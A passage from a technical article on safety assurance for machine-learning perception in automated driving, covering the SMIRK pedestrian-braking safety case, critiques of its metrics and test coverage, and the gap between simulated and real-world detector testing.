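Hawkins describes the use case as a single iteration and notes that it leaves out some of the specification's requirements. In a full project, the developers would use the verification findings to revise the data, the design or the requirements. Hawkins gives the example of renegotiating the vehicle's task so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The haze result could support such a limit, but the developers would have to translate it into visibility and give the car a way to measure that. Rejecting poor images before they reach the detector could also help. Testers would then have to count the rejected frames too, or recall would be measured only on the easy ones.

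The use case works as an illustration because anyone can follow the chain from missed stop signs to a haze test and dispute a particular link. A supplier's bare statement that a detector is 95% accurate doesn't allow that. The weakness is that every link can have a supporting document even when the numbers on either side of it do not match. Hawkins calls the resulting argument compelling, but it would not be compelling evidence about an actual detector, because nothing in it bounds the share of stop signs that the car would miss.

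ISO is already working on a replacement for the specification, which has the status "to be revised". On October 7, 2026, the responsible subcommittee registered two parts of a new series of full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the AI technology or the application, so it is unlikely to contain miss rates for sign detectors. Two technical reports that ISO's working group on AI began in June 2026 are closer to the problems in the stop-sign example. The German standards body, DIN, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second would be a natural place for guidance on when a developer may count frames and when it must count whole encounters.

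## A pedestrian-braking system with a complete safety case in simulation

Hawkins's stop-sign example ends before the detector becomes part of a working vehicle function. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took that step in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. With partners from Swedish industry, they built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published its code and a safety case for its machine-learning component. Carmakers normally keep such documents confidential, so SMIRK offers a rare chance to compare each claim with the numbers behind it.

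### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a driver on country roads. Its radar tracks objects ahead, and the software computes the time to collision, which is how long the car and the object will take to meet if both keep their speed and direction. When this falls below four seconds, the software passes the current camera image to YOLOv5s, a small YOLO detector with about 7.5 million weights and a single class, pedestrian. If YOLOv5s detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the detection resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in the ODD, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

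The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the picture from them. It reconstructs pictures like those in its training data well, so a large error suggests unfamiliar input. Borg and colleagues first gave it whole camera images. It detected nightfall or heavy fog but missed a cone on the road, which changed too little of the image. They then cropped the area around each detection and stretched it to the average proportions of a pedestrian, which worked better. Within 10 metres the autoencoder still could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person, probably because the training data contained few close-ups, so they switched it off at that range.

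Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently and leaves the driver to react. This is defensible for a driver-assistance feature, but an ADS would have to slow down or stop for an object it doesn't recognise.

### Six stages and 34 artefacts

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins is the first author of its 2021 guidance. AMLAS divides the work into six stages:

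| Stage | Task | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet | Assigned both of the system's hazards to pedestrian recognition |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements | Wrote performance and robustness requirements, which reviewers from the partner organisations inspected |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes |
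| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | Trained YOLOv5s and tested it on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on unused data | Had engineers from a company that did not develop the model test it on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the whole system and record its known errors | Ran 38 simulated driving scenarios, then repeated them with small random changes |

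Each stage ends with an argument, which the team draws as a diagram. Together the stages require 34 artefacts. Twelve are argument templates and finished arguments. The others include three datasets, the trained model, the requirements, logs and test reports. Like ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS leaves developers to set the required level of performance.

### One pedestrian on an empty road

Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD so that they could finish the safety case, and the published account still takes up 69 journal pages. The car drives on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

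The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This is somewhat less severe, but the driver can do nothing about it. The requirements therefore allow a miss rate of up to 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres but only 0.1% false positives per image. The false-positive limit is less strict than it would be for the stop-sign detector, because SMIRK uses its detector only when the radar reports an imminent collision.

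Borg and colleagues took the 93% required for pedestrians within 80 metres from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in simulation that it was workable. They adapted other limits from earlier research. They didn't derive these numbers from a tolerable accident rate, so their method, unlike BMW's calculation, gives no way to convert a passed requirement into a number of injuries.

### Results for the detector

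The table shows the main results on the internal test data and the independent verification data. "Both" means the detector followed by the autoencoder.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal: detector | Internal: both | Verification: detector | Verification: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True-positive rate" within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| "False-negative rate" within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
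| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false positives. The team had set its confidence threshold at 0.448 because this gave about 0.1% false positives on the development data, where the only non-pedestrian object was a cylinder. The internal test data contained cones and spheres instead, and the rate rose to 0.42%. The autoencoder then rejected every cone and sphere. The 13 remaining false positives were pedestrians whose boxes had an IoU below 0.5, so braking for them would have been correct.

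Borg and colleagues calculate the 96% "true-positive rate" by dividing the 101,320 correct detections by all 105,588 images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian. The detector missed only 173 pedestrians, so its recall was higher, at 101,320 / 101,493, or 99.8%. Even a perfect detector would have scored 96.1% on their measure, and it would have failed the 93% requirement on any dataset in which more than 7% of the images were empty.

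Here the error makes the detector look worse than it is, but using the same denominator for missed pedestrians makes it look better. If nine images in ten contained no pedestrians, a detector that missed half of all pedestrians would have a "false-negative rate" of 5% and meet the 7% limit. The effect is small in SMIRK's data because about 97% of the images contain a pedestrian, but another team could apply the same formula to ordinary road footage.

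Averages also hide a weakness with partly visible people. On the internal test data, recall was 99.9% overall but 78% for pedestrians whose box touched the edge of the image. These made up 778 of some 135,000 pedestrian images and 169 of the 191 misses. Borg and colleagues call this group "occluded", but it consists of people entering or leaving the camera's view. The result doesn't cover a child stepping out from behind a parked car, because SMIRK's ODD has no parked cars.

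### What the autoencoder cost

On the verification data, the autoencoder reduced false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. It rejected 2,762 pedestrians that the detector had found, all within 50 metres of the car. In 2,546 of these images, the pedestrian was a road worker. The development data contained only two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so work clothes were presumably unfamiliar.

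SMIRK probably misses the road worker too often to meet one of its requirements. Each of the three pedestrian figures in the verification data went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres. The miss rate for the worker would then be about 9%, above the 7% limit, and another requirement says that SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues tested the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker. In the full driving tests, SMIRK braked for the worker all four times.

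The autoencoder also affected the requirement on consecutive frames. As written, the requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in two or more frames in only 1% of five-frame sequences. The results tables give the limit as 3%, without explaining the change. The detector and autoencoder together had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

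Filtering out unfamiliar input therefore reduces a detector's false alarms but makes it miss more pedestrians, most likely those of kinds that appear least often in the training data. Developers can measure this effect by reporting how many correct detections the filter discards for each kind of pedestrian.

As with the traffic-sign benchmark, the evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests. The verification data contain more than 200,000 images but only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a boy and the road worker. None of the three appeared in the detector's training data.

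### Choosing 25 scenarios from 2,430

For the tests of the whole system, the team described each encounter with a pedestrian by six parameters and divided each one into a few classes:

| Parameter | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Side of the road, or centre, where the pedestrian starts | 3 |
| Distance from the car | 3 |
| Pedestrian's appearance | 6 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 3 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 5 |
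| Car's speed | 3 |

These give 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. The five parameters for simple shapes give 324. The team used pairwise coverage to reduce these to 25 and 13 scenarios, respectively. This method requires that, for any two parameters, every combination of their classes occurs in at least one scenario. For example, a child has to appear at every distance, and every distance has to occur at every car speed. The method works well if most failures depend on only one or two conditions.

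The 25 scenarios can easily miss a failure that depends on three parameters. They include a child within 25 metres, a child coming from the right, and several adults coming from the right within 25 metres, but no child coming from the right within 25 metres. The six parameters have 1,062 three-way combinations of values, and each scenario covers 20 of them, so 25 scenarios can cover at most 500.

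The 25 scenarios don't achieve full pairwise coverage either. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one, so at least 30 scenarios are necessary. The published list covers 21 pairs. Some combinations make no sense, such as a pedestrian who walks alongside the road and never meets the car, but this doesn't explain all the gaps. For example, only the woman in business clothes moves straight towards the car.

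The ghost-braking scenarios have a larger gap. The plan includes stationary objects and objects that start on the road, but in all 13 listed scenarios the object moves in from the side. SMIRK was therefore never tested with a motionless object in its lane, such as a box that has fallen off a truck, although this is probably how drivers most often encounter objects on the road.

The car was also slow in many of the tests. It started at 6 metres per second (22 km/h) or less in 13 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and at 15 metres per second or more in only five. Several speeds don't match the plan. In scenario 6, for example, the planned speed was 15 to 20 metres per second, but the reported speed was 3.73.

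Pairwise coverage makes most sense when each test is expensive, as on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. If a simulated run takes a minute, running all 2,430 combinations would take less than two days.

### Two collisions in 25 tests

SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It didn't brake for any of the shapes. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with the numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10%, and these runs also passed. The detector took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, about half the time allowed.

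The two collisions count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. In one, the pedestrian began 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres per second, and SMIRK cut the speed to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. The other happened in the only scenario where the pedestrian moved straight towards the car. The pedestrian started 20 metres away, and the car slowed from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the impact.

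The short distance doesn't fully explain the second result. With the pedestrian running at 3 metres per second, there was about one second before impact, and even moderate braking at 5 metres per second squared would have slowed the vehicle by about 5 metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked without delay, but they measure the delay from when the radar software reports a time to collision below four seconds. If that report came late, the measured delay would still be zero. A late report is only a possible explanation, but it shows why a test of the whole system should also have a pass criterion for the outcome, such as the speed at impact.

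Twenty-five successful brakings are weak statistical evidence. Even if they were a random sample of real encounters, they would only support a failure rate below about 12%. They mainly show that the components work together.

### What "complete" means

Borg and colleagues call the safety case complete because it contains every artefact that AMLAS requires and links them in an argument. A reader can trace ghost braking to the limit on false positives, and from there to the images that exceeded it. This justifies using SMIRK as a worked example and as a test bed for other methods. It also supports the claim that the learned component performs well on this simulated road, with the exceptions above.

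The safety case doesn't justify putting SMIRK into a car. In the notes that accompany the code, the research institute RISE forbids any use in real vehicles. RISE also says it assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262. The safety case leaves out deliberate attacks, and Borg and colleagues recommend real-world tests because simulated results may not hold outside simulation.

Several of the team's lessons concern the simulator. A simulated scene contains only what someone has put in it, so the detector never had to ignore the bins, bushes, animals and signposts of a real road. The team had to add images of cylinders before the detector could tell simple shapes from people. The simulated radar gave all pedestrians one signature and all shapes another, simpler one, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

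Other lessons would apply to any project. The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what counts as a false positive, because newcomers could not see how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. It also had to decide how to rank trained models. By default, YOLOv5 gives 90% of the weight to an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The team used only the 0.5 threshold because an assessor can understand it more easily and because finding the pedestrian matters more for braking than drawing a perfect box.

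The project's openness also had limits. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. It was also hard to find anyone willing to store the 185 gigabytes of images. AI Sweden, the national AI organisation that agreed to store them, makes them available to its partners, according to its *SMIRK Dataset*, so an outside critic may have to regenerate them.

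### Finding more scenarios

SMIRK's data never show more than one pedestrian. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, consider this unrepresentative of city junctions and add 104 crossing patterns. In 8 of these, up to three people cross from either side in one of four groupings (4 × 2). In the other 96, groups cross from both sides with one of six delays (4 × 4 × 6). With so few parameters, *PCICF* could include every combination and didn't need pairwise coverage.

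They also use the patterns as a catalogue for classifying crossings in real video, and tried this on a Canadian dataset with more than 150 annotated crossing videos. This provides no new evidence about SMIRK's braking, but a developer could use such a catalogue to count the patterns that occur on roads in the ODD and check whether the test data contain them.

Another approach is to search for scenarios that cause failures. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use language models to do this, and intend the results as evidence under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. One model writes a scenario from a description of the system and its surroundings, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scenario. If the system does badly, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes a different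 one. Engineers can group the failures by their written descriptions to find possible triggering conditions.

Hodge and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a room without hitting obstacles. They used 512 scenarios from the language models and 512 from each of two random generators, and ran each scenario 50 times. The language models' scenarios caused more failures, and the robot had particular trouble with clusters of obstacles near its starting point. But these scenarios usually had the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the number of obstacles and tiles rather than their arrangement. A random generator that always used the maximum numbers would have been a fairer comparison.

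The method would need further work for a braking system, because the obstacles and tiles in this experiment don't move. It also can't show how often a system will fail, because the scenarios are deliberately unusual. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage and recommend using the method alongside random scenarios. For SMIRK, a search might have found the weakness with road workers sooner, but testers would still need a random sample of encounters to estimate how often it occurs.

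### Recording doubts about a safety case

AMLAS helps a team collect evidence for its claims, but a team that wants to finish may not look hard for evidence against them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes how Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, formally adds "defeaters" to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold. The developers have to refute it, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. The aim is a safety case that no credible new information would overturn.

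One claim about SMIRK is that the component recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance. A defeater would be that the autoencoder rejects about 9% of the close-range images of the road worker. The team could add workers to the training data and repeat the test with new figures, or exclude roadworks from the ODD. It could also accept the risk on the grounds that the driver can brake, but it would have to say so in the safety case. Someone would also have to justify changing the limit on five-frame sequences from 1% to 3%.

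To help people think of possible defeaters, Chen and colleagues, of the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divide each phase of development into six topics: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They look for claims, evidence and possible defeaters under each one. Under "measurement", for example, a reviewer of SMIRK might ask what the 96% was a percentage of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 still lacks good ways to measure confidence and to manage the doubts that remain. An assessor who receives a list of accepted defeaters therefore has to judge whether there are too many.

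## The same driving tests in simulation and on a real vehicle

Every test result in SMIRK's safety case came from a simulator. An obvious objection, or defeater, is that the detector would do worse on a real road. Answering it requires running matching tests in simulation and on a real vehicle and comparing the results, because more simulated tests alone can't refute it.

The reality gap is the difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does in the matching real situation. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide it into three parts. The perception gap arises because simulated sensors produce different data from real ones. The actuation gap arises because a simulated car responds differently from a real one to the same steering, throttle and braking commands. Together, these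 two gaps cause the behaviour gap, a difference in how the system drives.

The gap between simulation and reality can mislead testers in either direction. If driving is easier in the simulator, tests miss real failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this false confidence. If driving is harder in the simulator, tests produce false alarms, and engineers spend time on defects of the simulator.

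Developers accept this risk because road testing also has severe limits. In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a system would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A software change may require new evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. In a simulator, testers can make a child run out from behind a van ten thousand times without endangering anyone. The simulator also records exactly where the child is in every frame, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. Testers can then repeat the encounter with the next version of the detector.

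### One model car, four kinds of test

For the 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor that reaches five metres. They also built its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track, with photographs of the real floor as textures. Motion-capture cameras around the track located the real car to within a millimetre. The team could then run the same scenarios in four ways:

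| Kind of test | Sensor data | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | simulated | real |
| Mixed reality | real, with simulated objects added | real |
| Real-world | real | real |

In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car drives, but its software receives images that the simulator renders from the car's current position. In mixed reality, the software receives the real camera image with virtual obstacles added. Each row of the table makes one more element real, so if a failure appears or disappears between two rows, the element that changed is probably the cause.

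The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns a camera image into driving commands, and it learned from nearly 180,000 images based on 50 real laps. The modular system groups neighbouring points from the depth sensor into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it.

The tests used three scenarios. The easy one had two obstacles on straight sections, and the hard one had an obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The third used a different room with a new track, floor and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The team also used the Fréchet distance to measure how far each path strayed from the real one. This is the largest gap between two paths when they are matched from start to finish in the way that makes this gap smallest.

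The table shows failed runs, with the average Fréchet distance in brackets:

| Scenario and system | Real-world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.53 m) | 0 of 5 (0.43 m) | 0 of 5 (0.27 m) |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.31 m) | 0 of 5 (0.32 m) | 0 of 5 (0.19 m) |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (3.25 m) | 5 of 5 (3.55 m) | 0 of 5 (0.30 m) |
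| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 (1.37 m) | 2 of 8 (1.49 m) | 4 of 8 (0.84 m) |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (3.73 m) | not run | 3 of 3 (0.40 m) |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (0.37 m) | not run | 0 of 3 (0.15 m) |

The easy scenario alone would not have revealed the simulator's problems. In the hard scenario, the end-to-end system failed every simulated run but no real run, so the simulated failures were false alarms. They persisted when the real car replaced the simulated one but disappeared with real camera images, so the simulated images were responsible. In the new room, the simulation did not reproduce a real failure. The real car left the track about 37% of the way round, apparently because the background was unfamiliar, while the simulated car completed every run.

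Software-in-the-loop tests also gave false confidence in the modular system. It never failed in those tests, but in eight real runs of the hard scenario it hit an obstacle twice and left its lane twice. When the team gave the planner the true obstacle positions, all eight real runs succeeded, so the failures came from perception, which had detected the obstacles too late, rather than from the planner or the controls. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the system failed twice, but at different places than in the real runs.

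These are small samples. All five failures in the end-to-end system's ten runs happened in simulation. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, five failures in ten runs would split this way only once in 252 times, so that result is fairly secure. The equivalent figures are one in 26 for the modular system and one in 20 for the new room. The match between mixed reality and the real world in the hard modular scenario is weaker than it looks, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with any failure rate from about 16% to 84%.

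A run that ends in a crash halfway round has a large Fréchet distance from a complete lap, even if the two paths were identical up to the crash. Much of the 3.25 metres therefore probably reflects failures already counted.

### Steering errors and image errors

The team measured the actuation gap separately by sending identical commands to the real and simulated cars. The simulated car turned left too tightly, with a radius of 0.98 metres instead of 1.79, but its right turns were only 14% too tight. In a test of sharp turns, its path differed from the real one by 0.38 metres, compared with 0.01 metres in vehicle-in-the-loop tests. The smaller difference is expected because vehicle-in-the-loop tests use the same physical car. With the same throttle for three seconds, the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% farther but at a 70% lower average speed, a result that is hard to interpret.

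These errors had little effect on the modular system's driving. When it knew the true obstacle positions, its simulated path stayed within 0.25 metres of the real one, presumably because the controller keeps correcting the car's course. The end-to-end network had no such protection from unfamiliar images. Simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to the real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93, on a scale where identical images score 1. Mixed reality did better here too because most of its pixels come from the real camera.

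### What a car in a room can show

The experiment shows that a simulator can produce both false alarms and false confidence, even when the scenarios match closely. It also provides a way to find the cause, which would work with a full-size car too. The failure rates don't apply to full-size cars, because the model car drove at walking pace or less in a room without rain, low sun or other traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap, but they expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and real cars.

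Neither driving system contained a learned object detector. The end-to-end network outputs driving commands without producing bounding boxes, and the modular system finds obstacles with a fixed clustering rule. The results therefore support a general warning about simulated perception, but they are only indirect evidence about pedestrian detectors.

Mixed reality has a particular weakness for testing detectors, because the simulated part of the image is the object that the detector has to find. A virtual pedestrian on a real street may be easier or harder to detect than a real one, and it may appear in the wrong position. The team compared boxes around virtual obstacles with boxes around real obstacles in the same places. The IoU was 0.90 for a single obstacle 1.2 metres away, but 0.29 for a pair of obstacles at 1.6 metres. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a detector that drew a perfect box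 around one of those virtual obstacles would be counted as missing the real one.

### Why a planner's simulator may not suit a detector

A planner receives a short description of each object, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, crossing at 1.4 metres per second". A simulator for testing the planner therefore needs realistic positions, speeds and reactions, but it could show the pedestrian as a grey cylinder. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, permits idealised perception in its virtual testing procedure, according to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues. That is reasonable for testing planning and braking, but it provides no evidence about the detector.

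A detector works from pixels or laser echoes, so the simulator also has to reproduce how light reaches the sensor and how the sensor records it. A reflective jacket sends headlight beams back towards the car, while a wet road reflects them away. A lens adds flare and blurs the edges of the image. In the dark, random sensor noise can hide the faint outline of a person in a black coat, but a simulator that omits the noise leaves the outline visible. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from October 2026, also lists cluttered backgrounds and the arrangement of objects among the differences between simulated and real images.

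Simulated lidar data also differs from real data. The strength of each echo depends on distance, material and the angle of the surface, and some pulses never return. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, measured the difference with autonomous race cars in Las Vegas. They recorded every car's position by GPS and replayed the same laps in a simulator, so both datasets contained the same scenes. The box around a car held an average of 219 laser points in the real data and 251 in the simulated data. The minimums were zero and five. The simulator also calculated echo strengths, but the team didn't use them because nobody had validated them.

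Detectors trained on the simulated laps had about 14% lower average precision on real data than those trained on real laps, and adding simple noise to the simulated points narrowed the gap. Huch and colleagues also cite earlier work in which detectors scored up to 87% mAP when trained and tested in a simulator, but at most 19% on real data. That comparison did not separate the effects of sensor errors from those of differences in roads, traffic and vehicles, which is why matched scenes are useful. The race track is still an easy case, with a single type of car and no pedestrians.

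The detector in a safety case has usually been trained on real images, and the safety case needs to establish whether the detector's errors in the simulator predict its errors on the road. Training on simulated data and testing on real data also reverses this setup.

### Comparing errors object by object

Testers can answer that question by running one detector on pairs of real and simulated scenes. Comparing only the average scores can be badly misleading. Suppose that a detector sees 1,000 real pedestrians and their simulated copies, and finds 900 in each set:

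| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found in reality | 820 | 80 |
| Missed in reality | 80 | 20 |

Recall is 90% both in simulation and on the real vehicle, so the average scores show no gap. But only 20 of the 100 pedestrians missed in simulation are also among the 100 missed on the real vehicle. About ten would overlap by chance if the misses were unrelated, so this simulator is hardly better than chance at predicting which pedestrians the detector will miss. An engineer who used it to look for triggering conditions would mostly find ones that don't cause misses on the real vehicle.

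Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, build on the same idea. They judge synthetic data by whether individual safety-critical errors match those on real data, and they tune the image generator to improve the match.

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) is the largest detailed comparison here. The researchers, from the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology, rebuilt 111 recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes, rendered images from the original camera positions, and ran three detectors on the real and rendered images. Besides mAP, they calculated "detection agreement". They scored the detections on rendered images as if the detections on real images were the truth, then swapped the two and averaged the scores.

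| Detector | mAP on real images | mAP on rendered images | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2% | 13.5% | 46.3% |
| PETR | 38.6% | 20.2% | 55.4% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4% | 29.1% | 76.6% |

PETR and BEVFormer perform equally well on real images, but BEVFormer appears far better on rendered ones. A developer who used simulation to choose between them would be measuring how well each one tolerates rendering errors. The gap between simulated and real performance depends on both the simulator and the detector, so a simulator supplier can't give one figure for all customers.

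Simulated and real results would differ somewhat even with a perfect simulator. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from digital twins of real junctions, notes that detectors also lose performance between real datasets recorded with different vehicles and sensors. Testers should therefore record the same real encounter at least twice, to measure how much the detector's results vary between real runs before attributing differences to the simulator.

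### Reconstructed scenes as test images

The rendered images in this comparison came from a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that stores the colour and density of every point in a scene. Training adjusts the network until its renderings match the recorded photographs. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a faster alternative, Gaussian splatting, which replaces the network with a large collection of soft coloured blobs and projects them onto the image. With either method, testers can move the camera or edit the traffic without having to model each building by hand.

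Both methods work best close to what the original camera recorded, but once the car under test brakes or swerves, the simulator has to render views that no camera captured. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car two metres sideways, BEVFormer's detection agreement fell from 77% to 60%, even after extra training to tolerate rendering errors. They had no real images from the new position, so they could not tell how much of the loss came from poor rendering and how much from a harder view.

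Lindström and colleagues left out the hardest conditions, night and heavy rain, because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare and spray at the time. Their renderer also treated every moving object as rigid, which suits cars but not the legs of a walking person. A pedestrian detector most needs testing at night, in heavy rain, and on people who are walking.

Editing a scene can also introduce lighting errors. *DecoupleGS* (2026) explains that reconstructions often mix lighting with shape and colour, so an inserted vehicle does not automatically get the right shadows and reflections. *Real2Sim* (2026) adds physics to Gaussian splatting so that objects can move plausibly, but this does not correct the lighting on them.

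A newer approach reconstructs the scene and then uses a generative model to make the rendering look real. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) compares the results with the original drives and reports an mAP of nearly 70% for one detector. The remaining disagreement comes from errors in the reconstructed geometry and errors in appearance. In the best version, the corners of reconstructed objects' boxes were still 0.57 metres from the real ones on average. A tester who didn't separate the two kinds of error could blame the detector or the image generator for an object that was reconstructed in the wrong place.

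Retraining the detector on images that look rendered can also narrow the gap. Lindström and colleagues trained PETR on real photographs altered to look rendered, which raised its mAP on rendered images from 20.2% to 26.1%. But its mAP on real images fell from 38.6% to 31.4%, so the gap narrowed partly because the detector got worse. The simulation results also apply only to the retrained version.

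### Right answer, different reason

A detector might also give the same answer on both images for different reasons. It could recognise a real pedestrian by the outline of the body, and the simulated copy by an unnaturally sharp edge where the figure meets the background. Changing the background could then make the two results differ.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, look for such cases. They find the smallest change to an image that shifts the model's output by a set amount, and map the pixels that changed. They then compare the maps for the real and generated images. *C-DFF* (2026) groups this evidence by the part of the scene it comes from, such as road or sky, so engineers can see where the model's attention has moved.

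Safaei and colleagues tested 96 image pairs with ten image generators and three models, for a total of 2,880 combinations. In 426 of them (15%), the generated image looked faithful and gave a similar output, but the maps differed strongly. The study ranked the combinations against each other and had no absolute standard for "strongly", so the 15% is not an error rate. The outputs also often disagreed. With the basic generator, the drivable road areas that one model marked in the real and generated images had an average IoU of 0.38. The method is a promising check, but it does not yet provide evidence about object detectors because none of the three models was one.

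### How much road testing a simulator can replace

If a detector makes the same errors on the same objects in simulation as in reality, testers can use the simulator to reduce the number of real tests they need. They measure the miss rate on a small set of real pedestrians and on simulated copies of them. They then run many more simulated pedestrians and use the results to correct for chance error in the small sample. Statisticians call this technique control variates, and the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues mentions a method, Sim2Val, that applies it to driving tests.

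With unlimited simulated runs, the fraction of real tests that can be saved without losing precision equals the square of the correlation between real and simulated misses. In the invented table above, the correlation is 0.11, so simulation would save about 1% of the real tests. If 80 of the 100 misses coincided instead of 20, the correlation would be 0.78 and the saving about 60%. Recall would be 90% in all cases, so a developer who reported only average scores could not tell these two simulators apart.

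The correlation between simulated and real results is hard to measure for a good detector because it rarely fails. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 would average 0.1 misses in 1,000 real encounters, so testers would usually have no real misses to compare with simulated ones. Testers can choose difficult cases, such as distant people at dusk, but they then have to argue that the simulator is equally faithful in ordinary cases. Running more simulations doesn't help, because every run repeats the same modelling errors.

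Published research rarely provides this kind of evidence. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 132 directly compared simulated results with real ones. But only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three used all four. Using several measures matters because better images may not change how a car drives, and a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies traced a sensor error all the way to a changed test result. They call for collections of paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and on the real vehicle. Outsiders can seldom supply the missing evidence themselves, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

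A developer can still use an imperfect simulator to search for failures, as long as someone repeats the important ones with a real vehicle. To use simulated passes as evidence of safety, the developer needs paired simulated and real tests in the same conditions, which UN guidelines also recommend. Those tests may need repeating after a change to the detector, the sensors or the simulator. A workstation ran the driving software in all four kinds of test, including the real runs of the model car, so none of them could reveal problems with a vehicle's own computer.

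## Testing the detector on its production hardware

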